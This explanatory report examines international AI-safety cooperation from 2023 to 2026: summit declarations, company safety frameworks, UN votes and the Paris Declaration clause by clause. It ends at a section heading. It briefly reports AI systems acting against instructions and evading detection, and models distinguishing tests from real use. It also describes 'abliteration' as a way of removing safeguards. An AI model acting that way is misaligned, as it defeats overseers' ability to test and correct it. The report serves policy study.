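# International Cooperation on AI Safety: What Governments Have Agreed and What Moves Their Support

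## What international cooperation on AI safety means and how support for it is measured

International cooperation on AI safety is what governments do together to reduce the dangers of the most capable AI systems. They compare evidence, warn each other of accidents and sign statements. In principle, they could also agree on limits and check that everyone keeps them. The subject became a regular part of diplomacy in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted other governments at a summit at Bletchley Park. Three years later, governments hold regular summits, the UN has two bodies on the subject, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. Governments have not yet agreed on any verifiable limit on frontier AI.

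### Frontier AI and the risks that cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by a mainly Beijing-based group with contributors from several dozen institutions, defines frontier AI by capability alone, with no fixed threshold for compute (the processing power used to train and run a model). This definition will stay current as models improve, but a treaty would need something inspectors can measure.

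The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Malicious use and malfunctions pose the risks that most clearly cross borders.

Misuse of AI can cross borders. An attacker in one country can use an AI model from another to break into a hospital's computers in a third. AI companies' own security analyses, cited by Bengio and colleagues, indicate that groups associated with states already use AI tools in cyber operations. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop such weapons. If that help led to an outbreak, the disease would spread no matter how strictly any one country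 had regulated its laboratories.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 that some systems from leading companies had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). At the same meeting, Clement Delangue, who runs the American AI company Hugging Face, described a cyberattack on his firm in July that involved an autonomous AI agent. Attacks of this kind can cross national borders.

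A race between AI developers or governments makes accidents more likely, because those that fear falling behind have a reason to cut testing short. Game theorists have modelled why rivals do this. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Testing therefore presumably takes longer, while a race leaves less time for it.

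A government acting alone can restrain its own AI developers and harden its own networks, but it cannot remove a risk that starts in another country's data centre. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI that put the United States at roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China at roughly 15%. If every other country switched its machines off, about a tenth of that capacity would go. If China alone stopped, three quarters would keep running in the United States. If the United States alone stopped, most of the capacity would go, but China would then lead and could take as much or as little care as it liked. Hardware shares are only a rough guide to who can build a frontier model, but the conclusion would hold even if they were quite far off.

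### Six degrees of cooperation

"Cooperation" covers arrangements that require very different things of governments. Six degrees of cooperation are worth distinguishing, roughly in order of how much freedom of action a state gives up.

1. Shared facts: governments back experts who set out what the evidence shows. Example: the International AI Safety Report, which has advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations and makes no policy recommendations.
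2. Exchange of information: governments tell each other things they would otherwise keep to themselves. Example: the incident channel in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, which the United States and China agreed on in September 2026.
3. Non-binding commitments: governments state jointly what they intend, without any legal duty. Example: the Bletchley Declaration of 2023.
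4. Binding rules: governments accept legal duties. Example: the European Union's AI Act, which applies across its member states.
5. Verified limits: governments accept a ceiling or a ban, and let others check that they keep it. Frontier AI has no example; in arms control, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases under the New START treaty.
6. Joint institutions with powers of their own: governments hand some authority to a common body. Frontier AI again has no worldwide example; the usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites.

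This order measures how tightly governments bind themselves, not how much safety results. In September 2026 all the members of the G20, the group of large economies, including China and Russia, backed a set of non-binding "Carolina Principles" on emerging technologies, as reported in InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). This support is unusually wide, and the supporters favour flexible, sector-by-sector rules and no new regulators. G20 leaders are due to take up the principles at their meeting, which WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December.

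Governments can also found an organisation without giving it power. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. By that description, it is much closer to an information exchange than to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

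### Whose consent matters

Agreements that limit how companies train frontier models, with or without verification, cannot work without the United States and China, because the developers are there. The same is true of any institution meant to inspect those companies. For looser degrees of cooperation, the two countries' consent is useful but not always necessary. The UN General Assembly created its 40-member scientific panel by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. AP (2026) reported that the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over strong objections from the United States. The panel published its first findings that summer, but the vote gave it no power to enter American laboratories.

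The states in the chip supply chain have a different kind of leverage. Frontier models need specialised chips, and only a few places, chiefly Taiwan and the Netherlands, make the most advanced ones or the machines that produce them. The United States has gathered many supplier and partner states into Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, with Taiwan endorsing the principles in a separate statement. A cap on compute would be much less effective if these states kept selling to countries outside it. They can also restrict access to chips for a country that has not agreed to any limits. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets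 Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Such restrictions may slow a rival, but they are a substitute for an agreement with it.

The European Union matters because it is a large market and can pass binding laws for any company that wants to sell there, wherever the company is based. It can do this without other governments' agreement, but it has no leverage over companies that choose not to sell there.

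Other countries take part as users of AI and as voters at the UN. Their consent matters most for establishing shared facts, for reporting incidents, because an attack can start or land anywhere, and for the legitimacy of whatever the big powers arrange. They may well want something in return, such as help with capacity-building. The consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

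### Yardsticks of support

A government's support for cooperation can be measured in six ways: by its speeches, the agreements it signs, its votes, the money and staff it commits, its domestic laws, and its compliance with what it has already agreed to.

Speeches are the easiest evidence of a government's support to find and the least reliable. On 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, President Trump told other leaders "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The same day, he and President Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Anyone scoring governments by what their leaders say could count Trump as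 either a supporter or an opponent of cooperation.

Signatures are only a slightly better measure of support. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. Scoop's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution On Artificial Intelligence* reports that more than 120 other states sponsored or backed it. A Chinese resolution followed in July with the support of 140 countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The UN has 193 members, so at least 67 of them must have backed both. The two texts did not contradict each other, so a government could honestly support both, but its support for either one is weak evidence of what it would do if it had to choose.

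A contested vote forces a choice, but the reasons behind it vary. In late November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian-drafted resolution on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported, so it would be a mistake to count 57 governments as opponents of cooperation. (Even the tally needs care: EconoTimes, relaying a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) gives 42.)

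UN members can vote for far more new work than they pay for. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026) reports that unpaid dues to the regular budget reached a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and that only 95 members had paid their 2026 dues in full by 25 March 2026. The 2026 budget was $3.45 billion, with resources down about 15% and staffing down nearly 19%, according to the United Nations. These are general dues, so a member that pays late may have no view on AI.

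Domestic law is a better measure of support because it affects companies that can object. Tanner and colleagues describe the EU and the United States as moving carefully in the summer of 2026. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, though its transparency rules took effect in August. In the United States, a June executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Compliance would be the best measure, but it can be used only where a government has made a commitment specific enough to violate.

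Incident reporting is the clearest example of why acts that require effort should count for more when measuring support. The March 2024 resolution urged all states to develop and support frameworks for governing AI. Backing it took about the same effort whether or not a government intended to act, so the list of backers doesn't show which governments did. A working system for reporting AI incidents and near misses needs staff, procedures and companies willing or obliged to disclose embarrassing failures, so a government with no interest in the matter is unlikely to set one up. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026 and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements of this kind. Identifying those countries would give an observer more information about support than the full list of the resolution's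 backers.

The comparison is imperfect. The conference chose its 24 countries for its own analysis and warns against reading the results as a ranking. A poor government may also want such a system but be unable to afford it. Zambia abstained in the November vote because developing countries had no secured resources to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. Because some states can afford the same act less easily than others, inaction by a poor state is weaker evidence of unwillingness than inaction by a rich one.

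### Main events, November 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; governments issue the Bletchley Declaration |
| March 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts a US-led resolution on AI without a vote |
| May 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva; South Korea and the United Kingdom host the Seoul summit |
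| July 2024 | The General Assembly adopts a Chinese resolution on cooperation in AI |
| September 2024 | The Council of Europe opens its AI convention, a treaty, for signature; UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| February 2025 | France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris |
| August 2025 | The General Assembly creates the Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
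| December 2025 | The United States launches Pax Silica |
| February 2026 | The General Assembly approves the panel's members by 117 votes to 2; India hosts the AI Impact Summit |
| 15–17 June 2026 | G7 leaders meet AI executives at Évian, France |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The Global Dialogue holds its first session in Geneva |
| July 2026 | Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization |
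| September 2026 | G20 ministers back the Carolina Principles |
| 23 September 2026 | AI scientists and company heads brief a Security Council meeting |
| Late September 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Washington on an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| Late November 2026 | A General Assembly committee approves the Russian-drafted resolution, 79 to 57 |
| December 2026 (due) | The General Assembly votes on that resolution in plenary |
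| 14–15 December 2026 (due) | G20 leaders meet in Miami |

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Official texts show what governments have promised and in what legal form. UN votes and debates show how states divide and on what grounds. Talks between the United States and China show how much two rivals can agree on while they compete. Joint reports and joint tests of models provide evidence on whether scientists and technical staff can work together when their governments are at odds.

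The reasons a government changes its position are harder to establish. Comparing cases over time can suggest causes but will rarely prove one, because there are so few governments and so many things happen at once. Researchers use game-theoretic models to work out when a self-interested state would hold back, but the results hold only if the models' assumptions are right. Earlier treaties show whether rivals have kept similar agreements in other fields, and engineering studies of verification assess whether cheating could be detected. In surveys, experiments and simulation exercises, researchers ask people directly what they would accept, though the participants have nothing at stake.

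## Declarations and treaties: what governments have signed

Nearly everything governments have signed together on frontier AI is a non-binding declaration. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it, which means formally accepting it after signing. The table compares who signed each of the main texts, which risks it covers, what the signatories promised, who checks whether they keep their promises, and what happens if they don't.

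| Text | Who signed | Risks covered | Main promises | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (October 2023) | G7 governments issued it for companies to follow | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying models, bias, disinformation | Test models, report incidents, publish capabilities and limits | Companies report on themselves through the OECD | Nothing |
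| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Build a shared understanding of the risks; meet again | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul government texts (May 2024) | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Work towards common risk thresholds | Nobody | Nothing |
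| Seoul company commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Severe risks, as each company defines them | Publish a safety framework; stop if risks stay too high | Companies themselves | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention (opened September 2024) | 13 signatories by February 2025, including the US, UK and EU | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Assess and reduce risks; give victims remedies | Reports to a conference of the parties; national oversight bodies | Negotiation between the parties |
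| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | About 60, including China, without the US and UK | Unequal access, energy use, information integrity | Continue cooperation | Nobody | Nothing |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | The US, China, EU, UK, Russia, Iran and others | "Secure and trusted AI", one heading of seven | Cooperate under seven headings | Nobody | Nothing |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | 9 governments; 9 or 10 companies | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; loss of control | Common evaluation framework, public repository, incident warnings, shutdown mechanisms | Independent evaluators "where appropriate"; national authorities | Nothing |
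| San Francisco Declaration (November 2026) | 10 governments, including the US | Theft and smuggling of technology, attacks on infrastructure, economic coercion | Protect AI supply chains together | Nobody | Nothing |

The last column hardly varies because a government can break a declaration without breaking any law. The promises vary much more in precision, and outsiders can at least check whether a signatory has kept a precise one.

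### Hiroshima, Bletchley and Seoul

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, produced the earliest of these texts. Its governments set up the Hiroshima process under Japan's presidency in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. Under the code's eleven points, developers should test their models, report incidents, publish what the models can and cannot do, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Its list of risks was quite specific for its time, including models that copy themselves or train other models as well as help with weapons and cyberattacks.

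Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, has published developers' answers to a standard questionnaire about the code. The developers describe their own practice, and nobody audits the answers. The process extends beyond the G7. The National, an Emirati newspaper, reports that the United Arab Emirates was invited in 2024 to join 49 other countries in the process's Friends Group.

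The Bletchley Declaration came two days after the code. Its signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and named loss of control as one way this might happen. They promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country, and meet again. The declaration matters mainly because the United States and China both signed on to that description of the danger.

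At the Seoul summit in May 2024, fewer governments signed, but their promises were more specific. Ministers named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping a non-state group obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They also said they would work on thresholds, the levels of capability or risk above which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and develop proposals before the next summit, in France.

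Sixteen companies signed a separate set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included the leading American developers and a few Chinese ones, such as Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework had to explain how the company would measure severe risks, at what threshold it would consider them intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that threshold. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. Taken literally, this is the strongest promise in any of the voluntary texts, although each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it.

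### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check, because anyone can look for the framework online. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed up had published one by the time *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues then assessed the frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the whole process. The twelve companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate and did not specify the capabilities at which it would pause development.

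These scores are low partly because the study's criteria are stricter than the Seoul commitments, which let companies define thresholds in several ways and do not require a numerical risk limit. A company could therefore keep to the wording and still score badly. The missing pause thresholds are a more serious problem, since a promise to stop at a threshold means little if the threshold is undefined. The study also covers only documents, so companies may be more or less careful in practice than their frameworks suggest.

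Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which covers an earlier set of American pledges from 2023. They scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%. Companies may have good reasons not to disclose their security measures, so some of those with low scores probably do more than they report, but outsiders can't tell which.

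### Wide agreement in Paris and New Delhi

The February 2025 summit in Paris produced a much broader text. According to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, its priorities included making AI open, inclusive, ethical, safe, and sustainable for people and the planet. The passage on safety is short. In the version the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and promise to keep addressing the risks to information integrity. They adopted none of the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had wanted to prepare for the Paris meeting.

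CNW (2025), the newswire that carried the Canadian release, lists China and India as signatories but not the United States or the United Kingdom. A British government spokesperson, quoted in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, said that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with national security, but that Britain agreed with much of it. Britain also signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so its refusal to sign this text is poor evidence that it opposed cooperation.

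A year later, the United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, as did China, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Russia and Iran. MeriTalk, an American site that covers government technology, describes the declaration as non-binding, with seven "pillars". Only the pillar on secure and trusted AI is plainly about safety. The others cover wider sharing of AI resources, growth and social benefit, science, social empowerment, skills, and the efficiency and resilience of AI systems. Governments that agree on little else could sign the declaration because it required little of them on the contested questions.

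The United States and China have both signed two of the summit declarations in the table, Bletchley and New Delhi. Neither declaration contains a promise that an outsider could show either government had broken.

### The Paris Declaration of November 2026, clause by clause

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 people in Paris, including heads of government, company executives and researchers. The meeting continued contacts between leaders and AI companies that had begun at the G7 summit in Évian in June, according to the French presidency's account in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

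The official lists of signatories differ too. The Dutch government lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Canadian prime minister's list, as relayed in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan, and four civil society organisations. The text remains open to new signatories, so the three governments may have joined after Canada issued its list, but that would not explain why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch one.

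The American Treasury Secretary attended the meeting, but the United States did not sign the declaration. Neither did China, Google or Meta, as the Canadian technology site BetaKit noted. Two of the leading American developers did sign, but the US government, which could compel them to comply, has made no commitment under it.

The verbs in this text matter because the signatories "commit" or "agree" to do some things but only "recognize" or "acknowledge" that other things matter.

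#### Risk evaluation

Governments, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to focus on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from growing autonomy, including loss of control. They want common technical standards and testing methods that keep pace with the models, and see a role for the existing international network of government testing institutes. They set no deadline and put nobody in charge of writing the framework.

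All signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. How much this requires depends on the country, because signatories have nothing to comply with where no authority has set or recognised a standard. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies, and the United States has ruled out mandatory licensing in its scheme for testing models before release.

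Developers separately promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways that are consistent with existing practices and arrangements. A developer that gives outsiders very little access today could argue that giving them more would be inconsistent with its existing practices.

#### The public repository

The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository could hold risk assessments, stress-test results, benchmarking tools and protocols for red-teaming (attempts by experts to make a model misbehave). Global News, the Canadian broadcaster, pointed out that a standard format would let readers compare different developers' models, which they cannot do with the companies' own cryptic warnings.

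This is probably the easiest clause to check, because in a year it will be clear whether the repository exists. Its value will depend on who decides which findings are sensitive, which the declaration doesn't specify. A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack, for example, would be dangerous to publish. The most alarming results are therefore the most likely to be left out, and the repository may cover methods better than findings.

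#### Incident warning

The signatories commit in general terms to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the detailed wording is weaker. They recognise the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, so that companies and governments classify incidents in the same way and tell each other promptly about serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and warning signs of serious harm. They also see value in exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. According to the French presidency's summary, as relayed by ABC Color, the signatories are studying the creation of such a mechanism. That wording assumes a new mechanism would help, which the declaration leaves open.

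The clause doesn't specify how serious an incident must be before a company reports it, or how soon the company must do so, so a company could wait three months and still claim to have been timely. Governments make a firmer promise to whistleblowers, committing to offer secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

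#### Interruption of models

Developers commit to building a way to shut down any model "within their control", including models still in training or used only by the company's own staff. Including these models is important because a developer may run a new model internally for months before selling access to it, and a safety promise that began at release would not cover that period.

The words "within their control" exclude open-weight models that other people have already downloaded, since a developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Several signatories, including Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, publish open-weight models. The developers acknowledge the risk when users remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which edits the weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. They promise no particular remedy and want to preserve the benefits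 of open-weight development.

More importantly, the clause requires developers to have an off switch but does not require them to use it. In Seoul, companies at least promised to stop if risks stayed above a threshold. The Paris signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork but do not repeat that promise.

#### Liability

Governments "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible when a model causes large-scale damage, both to protect those affected and to give companies legal certainty. They do not decide whether the developer, the firm that deployed the model or the user should pay, or which country's courts should hear the case if the victims and the developer are in different countries. In the French presidency's account, as reported by ABC Color, policymakers "committed" to clarifying responsibilities, which is again stronger than the text.

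#### What the signatories left out

Seven weeks earlier, on 22 September 2026, Canada, Finland, Norway and 17 other countries, including some of the Paris signatories, issued a joint statement at the United Nations. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that they urged UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The Paris signatories list verification among the areas that need immediate results, but none of their three main commitments creates a way for one government to check on another. The UN statement goes only modestly further, because it asks members only to explore an institution.

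### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, six days after the Paris meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains. The State Department's announcement, as reported in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, counts nine. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow within days.

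These governments use "security" in a different sense from the Paris signatories. They promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that the industry relies on. They also want coordinated action against economic coercion and "non-market policies and practices". They agreed to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. The framework has two areas, sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and testing models for dangerous capabilities is not one of them.

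Some of this could still reduce the risks of frontier AI. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so better protection against theft helps keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them. But a government could carry out every promise in the declaration while its developers skipped their safety tests.

The AI declaration grew out of Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain initiative. In the Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration*, the initiative's members call reliable supply chains "indispensable to our mutual economic security". At their June 2026 summit, the United States also gathered signatures for the declaration on AI policy. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 35 economies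 backing it, nearly four times the number of governments that signed the Paris Declaration. Bean is optimistic about the initiative's prospects but also reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

Japan and the United Kingdom signed in both Paris and San Francisco. They evidently saw no conflict between evaluating models with one group of countries and guarding supply chains with another. China objected to the San Francisco text. VOA quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as opposing closed and exclusive groupings in the sector, but the ministry also said that Beijing and Washington were still in contact about their leaders' meeting that week.

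### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-members also took part in the negotiations, and states outside Europe can join the convention.

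Parties to the convention must make sure that public authorities, and private firms acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. They must identify, assess and reduce risks, keep documentation, and give people an effective way to complain when an AI system has violated their rights. Each party must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but it can decide to impose neither and still comply fully.

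The convention exempts much of what matters for frontier AI. It does not cover national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided they still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. Research and development is also exempt until a system becomes available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer that trained a dangerous model and ran it only in its own laboratory might therefore fall outside the convention, although the Paris signatories thought this stage important enough to mention.

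Each party to the convention must address the risks from the activities of private companies that do not work for a government, but it may choose whether to apply the convention's rules to these companies or use "other appropriate measures". That wording leaves a state plenty of room to rely on voluntary commitments.

Each party to the convention must report to a conference of all the parties on what it has done to comply, within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also have independent national oversight bodies with the resources and powers they need. There is no international inspectorate, and there are no fines. If two parties disagree about what the convention means or how to apply it, they should settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means.

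The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. This threshold is low enough that small states could meet it without any country that has a frontier developer. The Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 13 signatories as of 11 February 2025: Andorra, Canada, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Moldova, Montenegro, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Switzerland and Ukraine signed later that spring. None of the 13 had ratified by that February, so the convention was not yet binding on any of them. The United States signed under President Biden, but signing does not oblige it to ratify.

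### Do voluntary texts change anything?

Critics of the 2026 Paris text mostly like its contents. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in it, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA also thinks the text lacks enforcement. The scores for the Seoul frameworks support this criticism. Eight of 20 companies had not published a framework, and they suffered no penalty.

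Defenders of voluntary texts argue that the texts set standards that laws later adopt. On this view, companies write safety frameworks because they promised to in Seoul, legislators see that it can be done, and a law then requires every company to write one.

Developers first promised to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and such frameworks now appear in both European and Californian rules. In July 2025 the European Commission received the final code of practice for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers who sign the code must adopt a safety and security framework and keep to it. Signing is voluntary, but the duties beneath the code are law, and the Commission can fine companies that break them. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow such a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.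 The California law built directly on voluntary practice. In its findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already made these frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough.

It is less clear how much credit the Seoul summit deserves. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023, before the summit. The summit probably spread the practice to companies that would otherwise have been slower to adopt it, and gave legislators more examples. But the idea came from the companies, and California might well have passed a similar law without the summit.

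The ministers promised to work on common risk thresholds, with proposals due before the French summit of February 2025. The summit's statement contained no thresholds, and governments have not agreed on any since. California's law and the European code both largely let developers define the level of risk they find unacceptable. A developer can therefore be legally required to follow its framework but can decide, within limits, how strict that framework is.

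One promise was easier for companies to keep than the other, which may explain much of the difference in results. Some companies were already publishing frameworks, whereas a common threshold would eventually have obliged some developer to hold back a model it wanted to sell. Two cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that voluntary texts help turn existing good practice into law and are much weaker at creating limits that nobody has yet accepted.

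By that reasoning, the Paris Declaration's clauses on reporting and whistleblowers have decent prospects, and California has already put similar rules into law. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The declaration's clauses would mainly be useful for bringing such rules to countries that have none. The prospects of the shutdown clause are less clear. Developers can build the mechanism cheaply, but a law specifying when they must use it would meet the same resistance as the thresholds did.

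## The United Nations: votes, forums and the dispute over who should govern AI

Self-selected groups of governments signed the Paris and San Francisco declarations. In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote, so its decisions on AI also reflect the wishes of countries with no frontier developers or chip factories. The Assembly cannot order its members to do anything about AI. Members mostly argue about whether the UN should lead on AI at all and, if so, whether it should concentrate on the dangers of AI or on spreading its benefits.

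Many UN members have had few other places to take part in AI governance. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention. The G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. Those 118 made up about 61% of the UN's membership in 2024, though the share is probably lower now that broader texts such as the New Delhi declaration exist. The gap is a good argument for holding some of the discussion at the UN, but it doesn't show that the UN could run anything more demanding.

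The table lists the main UN decisions on civilian AI. Members voted on only two of them.

| Date | Decision | Proposed by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | United States, with 123 co-sponsors | No vote |
| July 2024 | Resolution on closing the gap in access to AI | China, with the support of 140 states | No vote |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | President of the General Assembly | No vote |
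| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | UN Secretary-General | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| November 2026 | Draft resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue (committee stage) | Russia, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea | 79 to 57, with 42 or 47 abstentions |

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

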